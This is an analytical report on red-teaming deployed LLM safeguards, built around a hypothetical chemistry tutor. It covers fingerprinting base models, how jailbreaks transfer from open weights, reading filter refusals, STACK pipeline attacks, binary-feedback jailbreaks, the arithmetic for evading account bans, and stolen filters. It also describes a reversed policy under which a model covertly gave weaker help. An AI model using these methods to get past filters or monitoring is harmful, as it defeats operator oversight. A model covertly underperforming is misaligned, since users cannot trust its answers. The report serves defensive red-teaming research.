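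An attacker may not need to use a product to find out which model it is built on. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) identified models from patterns in network traffic, with 98.5% accuracy among five candidates and 92% among twenty. Rewording the requests cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5% in a test where guessing would have scored 10%. Someone who can watch a school's network might therefore learn which model the tutor uses.

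The software that runs the model also leaves traces. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that individual hardware and software components can be identified from the small numerical effects each has on the generated text. This matters mainly to an attacker who wants to break into the servers, because two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, recently had critical security flaws.

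### How well attacks transfer from an open base model

If the tutor ran on an open model, an attacker who knew the model's name could develop jailbreaks on their own copy of the base model, with full access and no risk of a ban, and then try them on the tutor. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five public datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. Their attacker had the base model's weights and knew that the target was a fine-tune of it, but could not query the target. An attack counted as successful only if it got a harmful answer from both the base model and the fine-tune.

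The cleanest comparison holds the attack constant and changes only what the attacker has. GCG is an established method that uses a model's internals to search for text that weakens its refusals. Averaged over seven of the eight base models, its results on 100 harmful requests were:

| What the attacker has | Average success against the fine-tunes |
|---|---|
| Two other open models as surrogates | 9% |
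| The base model | 22% |
| The fine-tune itself | 50% |

(The average excludes Llama-2-7B because it was one of the two surrogates.) Knowing the base model more than doubled the success rate, and having the fine-tuned model itself more than doubled it again.

Tan and colleagues also built a stronger attack, which uses the base model's internal activations to learn which jailbreaks are likely to still work after fine-tuning. It succeeded 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the base. These rates somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the attack learned from four sibling fine-tunes made with the same recipe as the target, and a real attacker would have to make or download similar ones. However, a single sibling still gave 59% in one test, compared with 67% for three. The stronger attack also depended less on having the right base, and often still worked more than 60%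 of the time when the researchers developed it on the wrong one. As attack methods improve, hiding the name of the base may protect a product less than the GCG figures suggest.

These rates are for the models alone and don't measure how attacks transfer between filters. The tutor's input and output filters would stop some of the attacks.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked at similarity more generally. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared every pair. To measure how alike two models are, they fed both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others each model represented most similarly inside its network. The similarity score is the overlap:

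similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a red team can't treat an unusual base model as a safeguard.

### How much further training helps

Most of the fine-tunes in *One Leak Away* were light, each a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model this way took about 45 minutes on eight high-end chips. The tutor's fine-tune might well be similar. A further round of training on human preferences lowered the stronger attack's success rate from an average of 75% to 67%. The researchers tested only LoRA fine-tunes of 70-billion-parameter models, with attack success rates of 52% to 64%, and they note that full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result.

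eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Cursor's statement that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing power behind Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, handyai put Cursor's own share at 85%. If the two figures count the same things, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the base for the first model and nearly six times as much for the second. Tan and colleagues tested nothing close to these ratios, so their transfer rates shouldn't go into a risk estimate for Composer.

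Studies of other kinds of model give some idea of how much heavier fine-tuning protects a model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) fine-tuned speech recognisers on Polish recordings and attacked them with audio designed to fool the base models. Going from 30 to 1,000 hours of training data lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacked models that read brain signals. Under the weakest attack, accuracy fell to about 35% for models that kept the public base frozen and trained only a classifier on top, but to 55% for models that retrained the base too. Extra data seems to help less than changing more of the network, and neither removes the problem. Both attacks add small disturbances to a signal rather than reword a request, so the results may not carry over to language models.

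Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders and rescales the base model's internal numbers in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. The chosen order and scale work like Kerckhoffs's key, because an attacker who has only the public version practises on a differently arranged model. On four base models, PGP-Guard cut the stronger attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, while the existing defences they tried never got it below 47%.

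This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Reordering a network's units and then training it in the usual way should produce the same fine-tuned model with its units in a different order, and a user's prompt would work equally well on either. The rescaling must therefore account for nearly all of the protection, perhaps by changing how much fine-tuning alters the model. If so, a company might get the same protection more simply by fine-tuning differently, without having to keep anything secret.

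### What a base model's name reveals about training data

Knowing the base model can also help an attacker learn about a company's private data. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* examines attacks on a medical chatbot to learn, for example, what share of the patients in its training data were women. An attacker who knows the base model and the fine-tuning method can train many imitations on similar data with different shares of women, and learn how the share affects the words the imitations use. The study found this especially effective when the chatbot had been trained to produce only the doctors' answers and the patients' questions revealed their sex. When the chatbot had been trained to produce both sides of the conversation, sampling its output worked well and did not require knowing the base model.

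### When the base model is closed

The tutor's base comes from a frontier developer, which keeps the weights to itself. An attacker who learns its name can look up jailbreaks that other people have published for that model, or rent the same model and practise without the tutor's filters. But they cannot see its internals, so methods like GCG won't run on it directly, and the developer can monitor the practice and close the account. (Stolen weights would change this completely.)

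The developer's safeguards may also lead an attacker to practise on the wrong model. Fable 5 passes some flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so someone who tests a biology jailbreak on Fable 5 may be studying Opus 4.8's refusals. One-word questions about birds and desserts would correctly identify the product as Fable 5 but wouldn't reveal that some flagged requests go to another model.

An attacker can try to build a substitute for a closed model by training an open model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Angell and colleagues trained three open models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the most successful case the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in all three cases jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. Because the instructions were harmless, a filter for harmful content would have had nothing to catch. The targets were open models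 of at most 27 billion parameters, and a frontier model may be much harder to imitate. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes distillation requests, among others, to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic evidently takes the possibility seriously.

An operator whose product runs on a closed model loses little by assuming that attackers know which model it is. If the product runs on an open-weights model, the red team should have the base model from the start and develop attacks on it before testing the product, because a real attacker can do the same without appearing in the operator's logs.

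## What can outsiders learn about the filters?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a deployed system's filters, mostly because developers tell them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all notify customers' software when a filter blocks a request, and they often name the subject that triggered the filter. Customers don't normally see a filter's weights or the score it gave their request, but an attacker doesn't need either.

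### From the question to the answer

The chemistry tutor's sequence of input filter, model and output filter is the usual one, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). *STACK* expresses it as a formula. The input filter gives the question *q* a score *f(q)* between 0 and 1, and the output filter gives the model's answer *r* a score *g(r)*. The user sees the answer only if

f(q) < s and g(r) < t

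where *s* and *t* are thresholds that the operator chooses. Lower thresholds stop more harmful requests and also more harmless ones.

Even if the user never sees a score, ordinary use reveals several things:

- Whether the system blocked the request, which places a score above or below its threshold.
- Which part blocked it. A block by the output filter shows that the question got past the input filter. A block by the input filter reveals nothing about what the later parts would have done.
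- How long the refusal took. An input filter can stop a request before the model writes a word, so a very quick refusal suggests the input filter.
- The wording. A filter often triggers a fixed message, while a model's own refusals vary.

These clues can mislead outsiders about how much of a system's refusing its filter does, which is what the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) refers to. If someone uploads a picture of a dangerous recipe and the system refuses, the filter can appear to have worked even if it only reads text and never received the picture. In that case, the model did all the refusing. The study could establish this for two filters that the researchers ran themselves, but it doesn't extend the claim to commercial filters, because outsiders can't inspect what those receive.

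### What developers disclose when a filter blocks

Anthropic discloses the most about its filters. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, a customer whose request triggers a filter gets a reply marked as a refusal, usually with a policy category and a one-sentence explanation. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. The filter can act before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. If another Claude model takes over, the reply names it.

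Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each with its own format. A response blocked by a filter carries a refusal marker, a request that fails an input check returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. A customer can therefore tell a filter's refusal from the model's without measuring response times. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* includes Fable 5.2 among the models that return filter refusals.

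OpenAI's disclosures depend on the subject and the product. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. A user may see a notice that a request needs further checks, followed by either the answer or the message "This content can't be shown". In the API, OpenAI may hold back the answer while a check runs, and if the check fails, no text appears. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", for suspicious cybersecurity activity. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, returns an error that names the category of the flagged content, whether it was in the prompt or the answer.

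If an account has recently sent OpenAI many risky biology or cybersecurity requests, the extra checks that cause delays may run on everything it sends for a while, including questions on other subjects. Delays are then a less reliable guide to what triggers the filter, though an attacker can learn from them that OpenAI has noticed the account.

The tutor's students see only what the company that made it passes on. The company might receive a category and an explanation from the base model's developer but show the student only "I can't help with that". An attacker who has identified the base model can still read the categories by opening an account with its developer.

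Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, in order to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It bills requests blocked before any output in three of the five categories, including biology. The price is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. At Fable 5.2's $8 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked questions of 400 tokens each would cost $320. The billing policy also shows outsiders which filters rarely block harmless requests, because Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few such false positives. Cyber harm isn't one of them, so that filter presumably blocks harmless requests more often.

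What an outsider learns about the filters can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too much legitimate work. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. An attacker or tester who had mapped the biology filter in June would have had to start again. A red-team report should therefore give the dates of its tests as well as the name of the model.

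### Public relatives of private filters

Attackers can also study filters that resemble the one they want to beat. Anthropic has published a paper on its constitutional classifiers, the input and output filters that protect its strongest models, and *STACK* describes an open pipeline modelled on the one in that paper. Developers also disclose what their filters are for. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells customers that the filters on that model are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

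Some companies offer filters as a service. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points developers to a free Moderation API, which checks any text they send. Developers can also request moderation scores along with a model's answer. OpenAI uses "an internal version" of this service to check ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Outsiders can't easily judge how similar the two versions are. If they are close, an attacker could learn about ChatGPT's filter by testing the public API, without sending ChatGPT any messages.

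Other filters are available to download. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) lists ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers built on Google's open Gemma models, and WildGuard, a language model fine-tuned to judge safety across several kinds of harm. A company like the tutor's would probably use one of these or a commercial service, because training its own filter takes data and expertise it doesn't have.

*STACK* found that an ordinary Gemma 2 model, given written instructions and a few examples but no special training, was the best filter in its tests. It beat ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same model. If an operator builds its filter this way, only the prompt is private. That prompt is probably easier to protect than a system prompt, because a filter that can only output yes or no can't repeat its instructions.

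An attacker without a public relative may be able to make one, since *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that outsiders with modest resources can closely approximate a filter's policy from its visible decisions. (Someone who had stolen the filter's weights would have no need to.)

### Two scales of visibility

*STACK* comes from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its threat models place attackers on two scales, separability and opacity.

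Separability has three levels. With separable access, the attacker can run the input filter, the model and the output filter individually. With semi-separable access, the attacker has to send each request through the whole pipeline but can tell which part blocked it. With inseparable access, the attacker sees only the final result.

Here, a black-box attacker sees only a yes or no from each filter and the model's text, while a white-box attacker also sees the filters' numerical scores and can calculate how a change in the input would alter them. Some government testers fall between the two, since they see a filter's scores but not its weights.

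The published version of *STACK* marks which combinations occur in practice:

| | Can run each part alone | Can tell which part blocked | Sees only the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Pipelines made of open parts | The strongest current defences | Probably unrealistic |
| White-box | The attacker's own surrogate pipeline | Not realistic | Not realistic |

An attacker with full separable access to a real target could run the model without its filters, so they would have no reason to beat them. This kind of access still matters because attackers can have it to a surrogate, and because companies offer some filters as separate services.

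*STACK* treats the middle column as the realistic one for deployed systems. At the time of the study, the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which part of the system had blocked a request, and outsiders could work it out for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. The conditions in the right-hand column are hard to achieve even for a developer who tries. Cryptographers have the same trouble with side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that a system gives off while it runs. In 2003, researchers showed they could attack RSA encryption over a network by measuring how long a server took to respond.

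### Results under different knowledge conditions

The researchers protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with the Gemma 2 filters and attacked it with requests from ClearHarm, a test set about weapons. Unlike many requests in older test sets, these have no innocent interpretation. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if a judging model rated it as not refused, fully specific and fully convincing.

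| What the attack made use of | Attack success rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the filters | 0% | Not reported |
| Which part of the target had blocked each request | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| A surrogate pipeline with visible scores | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

A GPU-hour here is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. The 0% attack was non-adaptive, meaning nobody had designed it with these filters in mind. It failed even with 40 attempts at each request, so a red team that used only this attack would have reported that the pipeline stopped everything. The 71% attack cost around $1,000 in computing and the surrogate attack around $30, but neither figure includes the considerable cost of finding settings that worked.

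The 0% and 71% results are fairly comparable because both attacks reworded requests in the same way and made the same number of attempts. The second attack also included material aimed at the filters, and the researchers needed to see which part of the system was blocking their attempts to develop that material. But 71% was the result for the best of four final versions.

The gap between 71% and 33% is much harder to interpret. The surrogate attack had the surrogate's exact scores, while the direct attack had only yes-or-no answers. The two also differed in their training data and in how long they ran. Nobody ran one method under both conditions, so the 38-point difference doesn't show how much it helps to know which part blocked a request.

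The surrogate attack also used access that a real attacker might lack. To save time, the researchers chose which candidates to transfer by testing them against the target's individual filters, which an attacker who sees only the final result can't do. *STACK* argues that such an attacker could test candidates on the whole pipeline instead. That seems plausible, but the study did not try it. The 33% result therefore reflects slightly better access than the label "inseparable" suggests.

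The filters were also unusually strict. The researchers set each pipeline's thresholds so that it refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. If the tutor refused 15% of harmless questions at random, a student who asked 20 would have a 96% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.85²⁰). The tutor's refusal rate in actual use would probably be lower, since the harmless test set deliberately included questions that models often refuse by mistake. Still, an operator would have to loosen these filters before using them, and they would then stop fewer attacks.

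Other differences favour the defender. A frontier developer's filters are probably better than small open models with a prompt. The output filters in the study also waited for the complete answer, whereas many services check an answer while the model is still writing it. *STACK* says its surrogate attack would be ineffective against filters that do this. Anthropic's documentation describes such filters, so the 33% shouldn't go into a risk estimate for Claude. However, attacking one component at a time does seem to work on deployed systems, because the researchers also found weaknesses in the deployed versions of Opus 4 and GPT-5 that way.

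### What it would cost to hide the signals

*STACK* recommends that developers make filter refusals look the same as the model's own, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision. This would deny attackers the information that the 71% result depended on.

Uninformative refusals would also make things harder for honest users. Anthropic's automatic fallback picks a replacement model according to the category of the block, and customers who write their own retry need to know that a filter caused the refusal. OpenAI asks people who report a mistaken block to include the exact message they received. A biologist with a legitimate question might need to rephrase it, switch models or apply for one of OpenAI's trusted-access programmes, but couldn't tell which from an uninformative refusal. Outside researchers already find it difficult to tell whether the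 model or the filter has failed, and would find it harder still.

Much of this loss seems avoidable. The attack depended on knowing which part had blocked a request, while an honest user mainly needs to know why it was blocked. A developer could use the same category labels for filter blocks and the model's own refusals. An attacker would learn little from the label "biology", since they already know what they asked about. An answer that breaks off halfway would still reveal the output filter.

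Anthropic tried a much stronger form of concealment in June 2026. It disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card, its report on the model's safety testing, that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected loudly, some calling it sabotage, and Anthropic reversed the policy about a day after launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

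Anthropic's explanation contains the best argument for hidden safeguards. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, its developer team wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A hidden safeguard can be narrower because nobody is probing its limits, so it affects fewer innocent requests. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that false positives might rise. Visibility therefore also has a downside for honest users, though a different one from secrecy.

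The outcry is weak evidence against uniform refusals, however. A user who gets a uniform refusal still knows that the system refused, while Fable 5's users could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Anyone who tested its AI engineering skill on the first day may have measured the safeguard's effect instead. ChatGPT subscribers similarly complained that messages on sensitive subjects went to a different model, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that it wasn't clear when the switches happened. Both cases involved substitution without notice, which a developer can avoid while still hiding which part of the system blocked a request.

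*STACK* suggests equalising timing by running every request through all the stages, even after an early filter has flagged it. This adds little computation in normal use, because requests that pass already go through every stage. If the input filter blocks 1% of traffic, processing those requests in full increases total computation by about 1%.

Delay is the larger drawback of making input and output blocks look identical. Most chat products show an answer as the model writes it, but the operator would have to withhold every answer until the output filter had finished. A user would wait 20 seconds to see any of a 1,000-token answer from a model that writes 50 tokens per second. OpenAI withholds answers only for requests or accounts that it already suspects, which spares nearly everyone else the wait but lets attackers infer from a delay that OpenAI suspects their request or account.

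The third recommendation is to keep filters and their close siblings private, with no open-weight releases or public moderation services based on them. This would hurt small companies that depend on such services to protect their own products. It would also hurt researchers; *STACK* itself relied on open-weight filters. The benefit is also uncertain. The surrogate in the study used Qwen3 with a simple prompt, and the target used Gemma 2 with a more elaborate one. The attack still transferred between these different model families a third of the time, so withholding siblings would not have prevented it.

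*STACK* also advises developers to make the private filter different from anything an attacker is likely to have, by training it on private data or building it on an unpublished model. This seems better than the rest of its advice, because the extra work falls on the developer, who can still offer a separate public filter.

### When a yes or no is enough

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack could defeat strong filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI with hundreds of thousands of queries, learning only whether each input was blocked. A filter can't block inputs without revealing this. Hiding the filter's scores limits what an attacker learns from each query to at most one bit, but the attacker can make up for this by sending more queries.

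Operators therefore need to restrict the number of queries and watch for patterns across them. UK AISI recommends monitoring that combines traffic from many interactions, since a filter that judges one exchange at a time can't see that it belongs to a series. Its own test accounts were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have closed ordinary ones. A rough formula gives the number of accounts an attacker would need:

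accounts = queries × share flagged / flags allowed per account

If an attack takes 500,000 queries, the filter flags half of them, and the operator closes an account after 100 flags, the attacker needs 2,500 accounts. Raising the limit to 10,000 flags reduces the number to 25. An operator that can recognise accounts belonging to the same person would catch the attacker sooner.

OpenAI already acts on patterns like this. It warns customers who repeatedly cross its risk thresholds and can then cut off their access. This is harder with the chemistry tutor, because thousands of students reach the base model through one company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a stable, anonymous identifier to each user, so that it can block one student rather than the whole school system. The identifiers are optional, and they help only if the tutor's makers stop a blocked student from signing up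 again.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data. For these customers, it adds checks on individual requests, and a suspicious request may return an error immediately. An attacker with such an agreement can therefore learn sooner than other customers that a request looked suspicious.

Monitoring for high query volume would not catch every attack. The surrogate attack in *STACK* ran almost entirely on the researchers' own computers and needed only 40 queries to the target for each harmful request. A limit designed to block half a million queries would be unlikely to stop it. Defense then depends on how much the operator's filter differs from the surrogate and on whether anyone reviews an account that asks about the same weapon 40 times.

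Red teams usually need accounts that the operator won't ban, or they would spend their time opening new ones. They should record every query and every flag so that the operator can work out when its normal rules would have closed the account, and whether the attack succeeded before that point.

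## What does an attacker gain from stolen or leaked parts of a system?

A thief can run a stolen part of an AI system, or study it to attack the live service. Someone who runs a stolen model isn't subject to the operator's filters, monitoring or account bans, because those stay on the operator's servers. The model will still refuse some requests because of its training, but a thief can remove those refusals with further training. Tests of the live service can't measure the risk from a stolen model run elsewhere.

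Safeguard tests have to consider an attacker who steals one part of the system and studies it, but still needs the live service for the rest. Someone who steals the chemistry tutor's input filter can't get a chemistry answer out of it, but they can work out offline which questions it would let through. This attacker is level three on the working scale, the holder of a stolen part.

### Known leaks and thefts

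Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a fine-tune from a frontier developer. The known incidents involve other parts of a system or other kinds of companies, and some are only alleged.

| Incident | What outsiders got | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Miqu, January 2024 | A compressed copy of an old Mistral model | Mistral's chief executive confirmed it |
| Anthropic's internal files, March 2026 | Close to 3,000 files | Fortune reported it |
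| Claude Code, March 2026 | The program's source code | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model, but not its weights | Bloomberg reported it, and Anthropic said it was investigating |
| Copying campaigns, since 2024 | Millions of model outputs | US developers and agencies allege it |

Miqu, a leaked model, comes closest to a stolen fine-tune. It appeared on 4chan, where users guessed that it came from the French developer Mistral. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had retrained Meta's open Llama 2 to make the model, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly released model, in most community tests. The leaker apparently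 didn't need to break in, since the customer already had a copy. Mistral had watermarked that copy, which can help trace a leak after it happens.

The Miqu leak became public only because someone posted the model. A thief who wants to study a fine-tune has good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

The Mythos case is less certain. Mythos Preview was a cybersecurity model that Anthropic offered only to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group from a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used knowledge of Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. Hackers had earlier obtained that knowledge from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported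 that the guess apparently relied on how Anthropic formats the web addresses of its other models, and that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

If the report is accurate, the group combined an insider's access with a naming convention that probably looked harmless to whoever wrote it down. They didn't have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it couldn't do to someone with a stolen copy.

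### Fine-tunes and add-on weight changes

A stolen fine-tune lets an attacker use methods that need a model's internals on the exact model behind the product. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, GCG attacks succeeded more than twice as often when the attacker had the fine-tune as when they had only its base model. The attacker learns nothing about the product's filters from the fine-tune, though, so an attack that works on the stolen copy may still fail against the product.

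Many companies don't store a fine-tune as a complete model. With LoRA, they store only the small add-on. For each weight matrix *W* that the method changes, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + BA

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, or 0.8% as many. At that ratio, the add-on for a 16-gigabyte model would take up about 125 megabytes. A company that watches its network for very large outgoing transfers might catch someone stealing the whole model and miss someone stealing the add-on.

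The add-on doesn't work without its base model, because it contains only corrections to that model's weights. If the base has open weights, the thief can download it, add the corrections and get the complete fine-tune. If the base is closed, the thief can't run the add-on but can still learn a little from it. The dimensions of *A* and *B* reveal the base model's width, and such files often include the base model's name.

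The chemistry tutor's makers probably don't have an add-on that could be stolen, because when a company fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service, the developer normally keeps the resulting weights. But the makers have the tutoring conversations they used for training, and a thief could use those to fine-tune an open model. The resulting model would have a different base but would imitate the tutor's manner and perhaps some of its refusals.

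### Filters and their training data

A stolen filter is valuable mainly for study, because running it produces only scores, not answers. With the weights, the thief can calculate the score the filter would give any text, as often as they like, without sending the operator anything. *STACK* treats this kind of access to a real target's filters as unrealistic, which is correct unless the filters have been stolen.

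The filter's weights don't reveal its blocking threshold, which is a setting and may be stored elsewhere, but an attacker could soon find it. If the attacker knows a text's score, whether the live filter blocks the text shows which side of the threshold that score is on. Each well-chosen text halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to narrow it to less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who learns of a theft therefore gains little by changing the threshold and needs to retrain or replace the filter.

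A stolen filter also makes query-volume monitoring less effective. UK AISI's attack on filters needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the live service, which gives an alert operator many chances to notice. An attacker with the filter's weights can make nearly all of those attempts offline.

A filter's training data shows what the operator meant to block and what they meant to allow. The examples labelled harmful show which subjects, languages and wordings the operator thought of, and gaps in them suggest where the filter may be weak. The examples labelled harmless are probably just as useful, because they show how close a question can come to a forbidden subject and still pass. A thief can also train a copy of the filter on the data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's results on image classifiers suggest that the copy might be a good substitute for the original filter's weights.

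Some filters, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, learn from text that a language model wrote to match a list of rules. An attacker who had only the rules could generate similar text, so the rules may need as much protection as the training data. The data can also be dangerous if it contains realistic answers to the questions that the filter should block.

### Source code and internal documents

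The Claude Code leak is the best public example of what source code reveals. TechSpot (2026) traced it to version 2.1.88, which Anthropic had released with a 59.8-megabyte debugging file. Anyone could use that file to reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines of code, and copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It was the second such leak, after one that Anthropic had fixed in 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026).

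SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the leaked Claude Code source included the program's agent architecture, connections to tools and execution logic. The published accounts mention no model weights or filters from Anthropic's servers, so the leak probably gave little help to anyone trying to get weapons advice from Claude. But Claude Code acts on a user's files and runs commands on their computer, and the leaked code shows which actions it checks and under what conditions.

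Within days of the leak, the security firm Adversa AI found a critical flaw that let some commands skip Claude Code's safety checks, according to pete-builds (2026), a web page that tracked the leak. The timing suggests that the leaked code helped, but doesn't prove it. Claude Code runs on users' machines, and outsiders had already taken earlier versions apart to recover its prompts, so a patient researcher might have found the same flaw anyway. The leak also helped defenders, because Adversa AI reported the flaw. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when its code is public, and at least one of Claude Code's checks evidently fell short of that standard.

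Anthropic could not take the code back. pete-builds counted more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests, but developers rewrote the program in other languages to get around them. Criminals also used the publicity to spread malware. The malware was unrelated to Claude's safeguards but may have done more immediate harm than anything in the code.

Attackers can learn things from internal documents that they couldn't learn by questioning the model. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, revealing that Mythos existed. For the tutor, the most useful document to steal might be a staff rota. If it showed that nobody reads the logs at weekends, an attacker could do all their probing on a Saturday and open a new account on Monday, without needing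 the filter's weights.

A red team that assumes an attacker has stolen documents should specify which ones, as it would with stolen weights. The Mercor material seems to have mattered because it described how Anthropic arranges its systems. Another company's contractor might hold labelling instructions for a filter, which would help with a different attack.

### Copying a model through its interface

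Attackers can also build a rough substitute for a closed model, without stealing anything from its servers, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Since early 2026, US developers have accused Chinese competitors of distilling the US developers' models on a very large scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

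- MiniMax: over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding and the use of tools.
- Moonshot: over 3.4 million, which later included attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek: over 150,000, including requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

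OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a February memo to a US House committee (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes another campaign, which began by early July and aimed to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that users don't normally see. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced this reasoning. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

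The distillation campaigns seem well established, but accounts of who copied which model, and when, deserve more caution. Anthropic reported high confidence in its attributions, citing IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked parts of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), but some of the details can't be right. The document dates DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model came out before August 2025.

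None of these sources describes anyone using a copy to practise jailbreaks. The companies apparently wanted Claude's and GPT's abilities for their own products. But the amount of data they collected suggests what an attacker could do. Angell and colleagues made open models noticeably better practice targets with 52,000 harmless instructions, and the smallest of the three campaigns was almost three times as large.

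A copy made this way is rough. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that the copy's quality depends on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power they have. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls getting it right a research problem. The copy also has none of the target's filters.

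The copier's choice of prompts also determines which skills the copy acquires, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. Companies that want coding ability ask about code, so their copies learn little about how Claude refuses a question on nerve agents. Anthropic expects illicit copies to lack the original's safeguards. This makes such a copy more dangerous to run but less useful for study, because an attacker can't use it to practise getting past the original's refusals. An attacker who wanted a practice target would have to collect refusals as well, and a long series of refused requests is much easier for the developer to notice.

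Some attackers may not need to copy a model themselves. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, whose weights are public. If so, anyone can already download a partial imitation of GPT-4o and study it without leaving a trace in OpenAI's logs.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This could be a serious obstacle for a company that wants to match Claude's abilities, but less of one for an attacker who wants a rough surrogate, because a 99 percent cut to 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000.

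The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, which could also distort red-team results. Automated red teams resemble copying campaigns because both send many similar prompts on a narrow subject. If the developer's systems mistake testers for copiers, the testers may receive deliberately worse answers and conclude that the model is safer than it is. Red teams should ask the developer to exempt their accounts, or at least to record when it alters an answer.

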